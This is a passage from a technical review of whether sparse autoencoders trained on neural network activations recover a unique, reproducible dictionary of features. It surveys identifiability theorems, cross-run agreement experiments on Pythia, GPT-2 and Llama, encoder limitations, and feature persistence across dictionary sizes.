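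Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, design autoencoders around such subspaces. They divide the dictionary into blocks of a few columns and limit how many blocks, rather than columns, are active. Values within an active block can vary freely. Rotating a block's axes and adjusting its values to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the measure of sparsity, so the method does not determine the axes.

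Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the block method on synthetic sums of manifolds. The blocks reproduced individual manifolds with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder. Some advantage was expected, because the data followed the model that the block method assumes. In the vision model DINOv3, the method found concepts that typically had two to four dimensions. In the older Inception v1, Fel and colleagues found that a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous manifold.

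Formal guarantees for subspaces need further assumptions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves that when the labels of many tasks depend on the inputs only through one shared subspace, the labelled data determine this subspace but not its axes. A dictionary learner has no such labels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses activations alone and looks for perpendicular subspaces that are as independent as possible. In a toy model with two groups of 20 features, it found a separate subspace for each group. The method requires choosing the number and sizes of the subspaces, which is difficult when the true groups are unknown.

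Bhalla and colleagues prove that a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace is captured if k of the dictionary's columns span that subspace, the reconstruction error is low and the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). The result applies to an ideal sparse solver rather than a trained encoder. For a circle, k = 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3. A dictionary that covers the circle with 24 columns far exceeds this limit, since neighbouring columns have an inner product of about 0.97.

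Subspaces are less useful if a curve winds through many dimensions. Such a curve has only one intrinsic dimension but can span a large subspace, so a block of two to four columns would miss part of it. Olah suspects that networks bend manifolds this way to keep nearby points distinguishable. If so, the small components that researchers often dismiss as noise would matter.

A short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, a 10-degree arc stays within 0.004 of the straight line between its ends. Enough data therefore determine the curve's direction at each point, even if no low-dimensional subspace contains the whole curve, but not how to divide the curve into patches. If points cover a circle evenly, rotating all 24 dictionary columns by the same angle changes the arc on which each feature is active but leaves the average error and penalty the same.

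## Whether trained sparse autoencoders find one dictionary

The uniqueness theorems are about dictionaries that fit the activations exactly or almost exactly. A trained sparse autoencoder is the result of one training run from random weights. The activations may violate the theorems' premises, in which case there may be no single best dictionary. If there is one, training may not find it. Even with the right dictionary, an autoencoder may compute the wrong codes because its encoder is so simple.

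Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real network, so researchers train several autoencoders on the same activations and compare the dictionaries they learn. If the premises held and every run reached the optimum, these dictionaries would be identical up to order and scale. If they differ, then a premise is false or a run missed the optimum, but the comparison doesn't show which.

### How much separate runs agree

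Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 columns on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. An algorithm then paired their features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

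Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,072 columns on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to the feature paired with it in another run was only 0.10.

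Exact uniqueness would require a similarity of 1. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so even shared features can differ considerably.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research should prioritize consistency and that high consistency is achievable. With suitable design choices, the average similarity of matched columns reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language model activations. The share of matched features could still be much lower. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would fall below the threshold of 0.7.

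In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only their initial weights, and measured how often each feature recurred. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features had matches in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth had matches in at most 5%.

Removing these unstable features changed the model's next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Two autoencoders can therefore perform about equally well with partly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

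### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues give a formal version of their requirement that separate runs agree. Let two autoencoders, trained independently on unlimited data, have dictionaries D and D′ and codes ẑ(x) and ẑ′(x). The model is nearly identifiable if some matrix Π, which only reorders features and flips signs, gives

‖ẑ(x) − Π ẑ′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

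The tolerances ε_z and ε_D have to be small for this to mean much.

The condition on the codes is separate because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, as in the earlier three-column example. With a fourth column, the codes can differ completely. Suppose a dictionary's four columns are (1, 0), (0, 1), and the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) scaled to length 1. The activations (3, 3) equal 3 times the first column plus 3 times the second, but also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. If one encoder always used the first pair and another always used the second, their reconstructions would be identical but their codes would share no active features.

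Theorem 3.2 of Nelson and colleagues generalises this example. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses all the features can be matched in sparsity and accuracy by another encoder with different active features. The proof uses a special dictionary, whose columns all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so it doesn't show that training produces such dictionaries. The theorem also allows the second encoder to be any continuous function, including one that a standard autoencoder could not compute.

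### When two runs must nearly agree

Their positive result, Theorem 3.6, relies on a version of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. A dictionary has this property if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖D v‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every sufficiently sparse vector v, with δ below 1. The left-hand inequality is a quantitative form of the spark condition. Nelson and colleagues require the property only when the nonzero entries of v lie within two supports that occur in the data. This makes it practical to estimate from samples, and to encourage during training with a penalty.

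The theorem also makes these assumptions about both autoencoders:

- Every activation vector is bounded in length, and its reconstruction error is at most ε.
- Each feature is the only one that some two supports have in common, and any two features also occur in separate, disjoint supports.
- On each support, the feature values vary over a region with positive volume.
- For its chosen support, each code gives the smallest possible squared error.

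If ε is small enough, the two dictionaries and their codes nearly agree, and the differences shrink to zero as ε does. As in Hillar and Sommer's proof, the argument matches supports between the dictionaries and then intersects their subspaces to isolate single columns.

Nelson and colleagues later found a gap in this argument while formalising it in Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. The proof needs k varied activation vectors that share a support in both autoencoders, but the original assumption guaranteed this for only one autoencoder. The positive-volume requirement repairs the proof.

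The theorem's threshold for ε is extremely small at realistic sizes. The threshold depends on how varied the codes are, and the proof calculates the worst case for that variety from the number of possible supports. With 4,096 features and 40 active, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, and the permitted error is less than 10^−3,800 times the maximum length of the activations. Real codes may be far more varied than the worst case. Even so, the theorem explains only why agreement is possible in principle and does not predict it for any autoencoder in use.

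### Synthetic data and Pythia

Nelson and colleagues also changed the standard TopK autoencoder in three ways. They used a variant called AbsTopK, which allows negative feature values by keeping the scores with the largest absolute values. They added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the restricted isometry property. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

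Each version was tested on activations from Pythia-160M and on synthetic activations, which were exact sums of 40 out of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. All the autoencoders had 4,096 dictionary columns and 40 active features. In the table, dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine similarity of matched columns. Code agreement is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. Each row adds one change to the version in the row above.

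| Autoencoder | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: dictionary agreement | Synthetic: code agreement | Pythia: error | Pythia: dictionary agreement | Pythia: code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty added | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

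On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the runs agree almost perfectly. Most of the improvement in the dictionary comes from allowing negative values. The test's design partly explains this, because the synthetic feature values could be negative, and an ordinary TopK autoencoder needs a second, opposite column to represent a negative value.

The five-step encoder accounts for most of the improvement in the codes. With the earlier one-step encoder, the autoencoders reached a code agreement of 0.487. A separate sparse solver given the same learned dictionaries reached 0.913, so the dictionaries were already good enough and the one-step encoder was limiting the agreement.

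On Pythia, the same changes lowered dictionary agreement from 0.813 to 0.797, even though they gave the lowest error. The same happened on the image model DINOv2, where agreement fell from 0.836 to 0.807. Allowing negative values and changing nothing else gave the highest agreement on Pythia. The sparse solver also did worse there than the autoencoders' own encoders, so the bottleneck was different from the one in the synthetic data.

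### Why runs on real activations disagree

Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation. They think the five-step encoder's low error on Pythia shows that it is expressive enough, so training must be failing to find a common solution. The result could also arise if the activations had many almost equally good sparse descriptions, because a more flexible encoder might reach more of them, lowering both the error and the agreement. Nelson and colleagues also allow that 4,096 columns may be too few.

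Training can get stuck even when the mixing is exactly linear. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with two features that have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are active one at a time. The autoencoder uses one column, (0.5, 0.5), for both features and never uses its other column. Neither a small change to the encoder alone nor any change to the decoder alone lowers the loss, although the two true columns would give a loss of zero.

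Paulo and Belrose also blame local optima, and found that longer training increased the overlap between runs. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so too little training isn't the whole explanation. Local optima remain a possible cause, because a run stuck in one would not necessarily escape with more training.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained them briefly. These more reproducible dictionaries fitted the activations about as well as ordinary ones. This supports the optimisation explanation, but it is also consistent with different dictionaries having nearly equal losses. Comparing the losses of runs that found different dictionaries would help separate the two explanations. Clear differences would indicate that some runs had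 got stuck at worse solutions, while equal losses would suggest that the objective does not distinguish between the dictionaries.

#### The encoder

A weak encoder could cause disagreement even if optimisation worked perfectly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single linear map followed by a sparsifying function cannot recover every k-sparse code when there are more features than activations. This impossibility result is worst-case, like Garg and colleagues' bound on linear readouts. An encoder with several steps can come close to recovering every code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the encoder must be both expressive enough and well trained to return the best codes.

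In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate the best solution for a simplified autoencoder with no offsets or L1 penalty, whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder. If the overlapping feature directions form opposed pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary A minimises the reconstruction error, but the codes can still be wrong.

In one example, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The activations are therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which is the strongest in the true code, is now weaker than the first, and the third is missing. A better encoder would not help, because the second and third features partly cancel in the activations, and the returned code already reproduces the activations exactly with fewer features.

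In another example, three directions are 120 degrees apart and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), which does not even reproduce the activations. A sparse solver would find (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces them but is still not the true code. The encoder causes only part of this failure, since no readout can recover three active features from two dimensions.

Cui and colleagues conclude that standard sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. If no two feature directions have a positive inner product, the optimum recovers the true features as each feature's probability of being active approaches zero. This optimum is also unique if the autoencoder has exactly one column per feature.

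Extreme sparsity here means that inputs almost never activate more than one feature, whereas the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet can activate hundreds at once. But autoencoders used in practice have separate encoders and usually offsets or thresholds, which can suppress some of the interference. The result identifies real problems but does not prove that these more flexible autoencoders fail.

#### Sparsity and the form of the activations

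Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a wrong limit on the number of active features can make autoencoders mix correlated features. But Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less when the limit was relaxed, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, who saw the unstable share rise from 5.3% to 11.8% as the limit rose from 32 to 80. This suggests that too strict a limit isn't the main cause of disagreement between runs. However, a strict limit could also make all runs learn the same mixtures, so the setting with the highest agreement need not be the correct one.

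The activations may not be sparse linear mixtures. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs might find different ways of approximating nonlinear features with linear ones. Runs could then approximate the same curve with different dictionary columns, as in the example of a circle.

Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features rarely returned individually, but the subspaces they spanned were similar across runs. Linear mixing can have the same effect, so this result does not establish that the features are curved or multidimensional. In a simulation, they mixed 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions confined to one plane. The other 80 returned in almost every run, while those in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. The mixing was exactly linear, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the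 spark condition.

Training new autoencoders on the reconstructions ĥ(x) from an existing one would be one way to separate these explanations. The reconstructions are exact sparse linear mixtures, apart from a constant, and keep many of the correlations in the real data. The new runs could use the correct sparsity and number of columns.

If the new runs still disagreed, the disagreement could be explained without nonlinear mixing in the original activations. Replacing the encoder with a sparse solver and starting some runs at the known dictionary would show whether the encoder or the search caused it. If the new runs agreed with one another, the original disagreement would more likely come from whatever the reconstructions leave out, including any nonlinear structure.

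### Features that persist across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries can vary even if there is a single true one. Their Theorem 2, the recovery principle, makes assumptions similar to those of their theorem about parents and children, except that it assumes no feature occurs only when another does. Under these assumptions, a dictionary with m columns, where m is less than the number of features, recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common.

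Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Dictionaries for different datasets should share the features common to both. The guarantee is numerically weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of a constant times √m features, where m is the number of columns. For 4,096 columns, this is a constant times 64.

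The tests used text embeddings from two models by different developers. A match again required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 columns, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 columns. When Peng and colleagues compared the features' values on texts instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

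These results are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B. A small dictionary should contain mostly common features, and both studies found that common features match more often. Paulo and Belrose also compared much larger dictionaries and required the encoders to match as well as the decoders.

Between 26% and 59% of directions matched between dictionaries with 16,384 columns trained on different datasets. The datasets included texts from Wikipedia-based sources, texts from other sources, and two random divisions of the sources. Some pairs of datasets shared texts because one was the full collection.

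Peng and colleagues' baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Its directions matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Similar variance in the datasets therefore doesn't explain the overlap. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they can rotate considerably when two directions have almost equal variance. A harder comparison would use autoencoders trained on artificial data with the same variances and correlations but no sparse features.

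### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

The sparse linear model predicts the persistence results, so they are evidence for it. But autoencoders share an architecture and a training objective, which can lead them to the same wrong answer. For example, where feature absorption lowers the L1 penalty, runs that minimise the loss will learn the same absorbed features. Runs that reach the optimum described by Cui and colleagues would likewise learn the same dictionary and the same incorrect codes.

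A more reproducible design can be less accurate. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for a TopK autoencoder at nearly the same sparsity. But the ReLU autoencoder explained 83.3% of the variance, while the TopK autoencoder explained 89.2%. The L1 penalty may lead different runs to the same solution by favouring it over others that fit better.

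As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Agreement on the trained model therefore depends on something the network learned, not only on how the autoencoders were trained.

But that learned structure need not be a sum of features. Suppose a network sorted its inputs into 1,000 groups and gave each group its own direction, with activations of varying length along it. Autoencoders with one active feature per input could all find the same 1,000 columns. The dictionary would be unique and reproducible, but nothing in the data would show that the network adds features together.

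Testing whether features add requires inputs that combine them in new ways. Researchers could fit a dictionary to data in which two features occur only separately, then check whether the same two columns reconstruct the activations when both occur. Agreement between runs on the original data does not show whether the features add.
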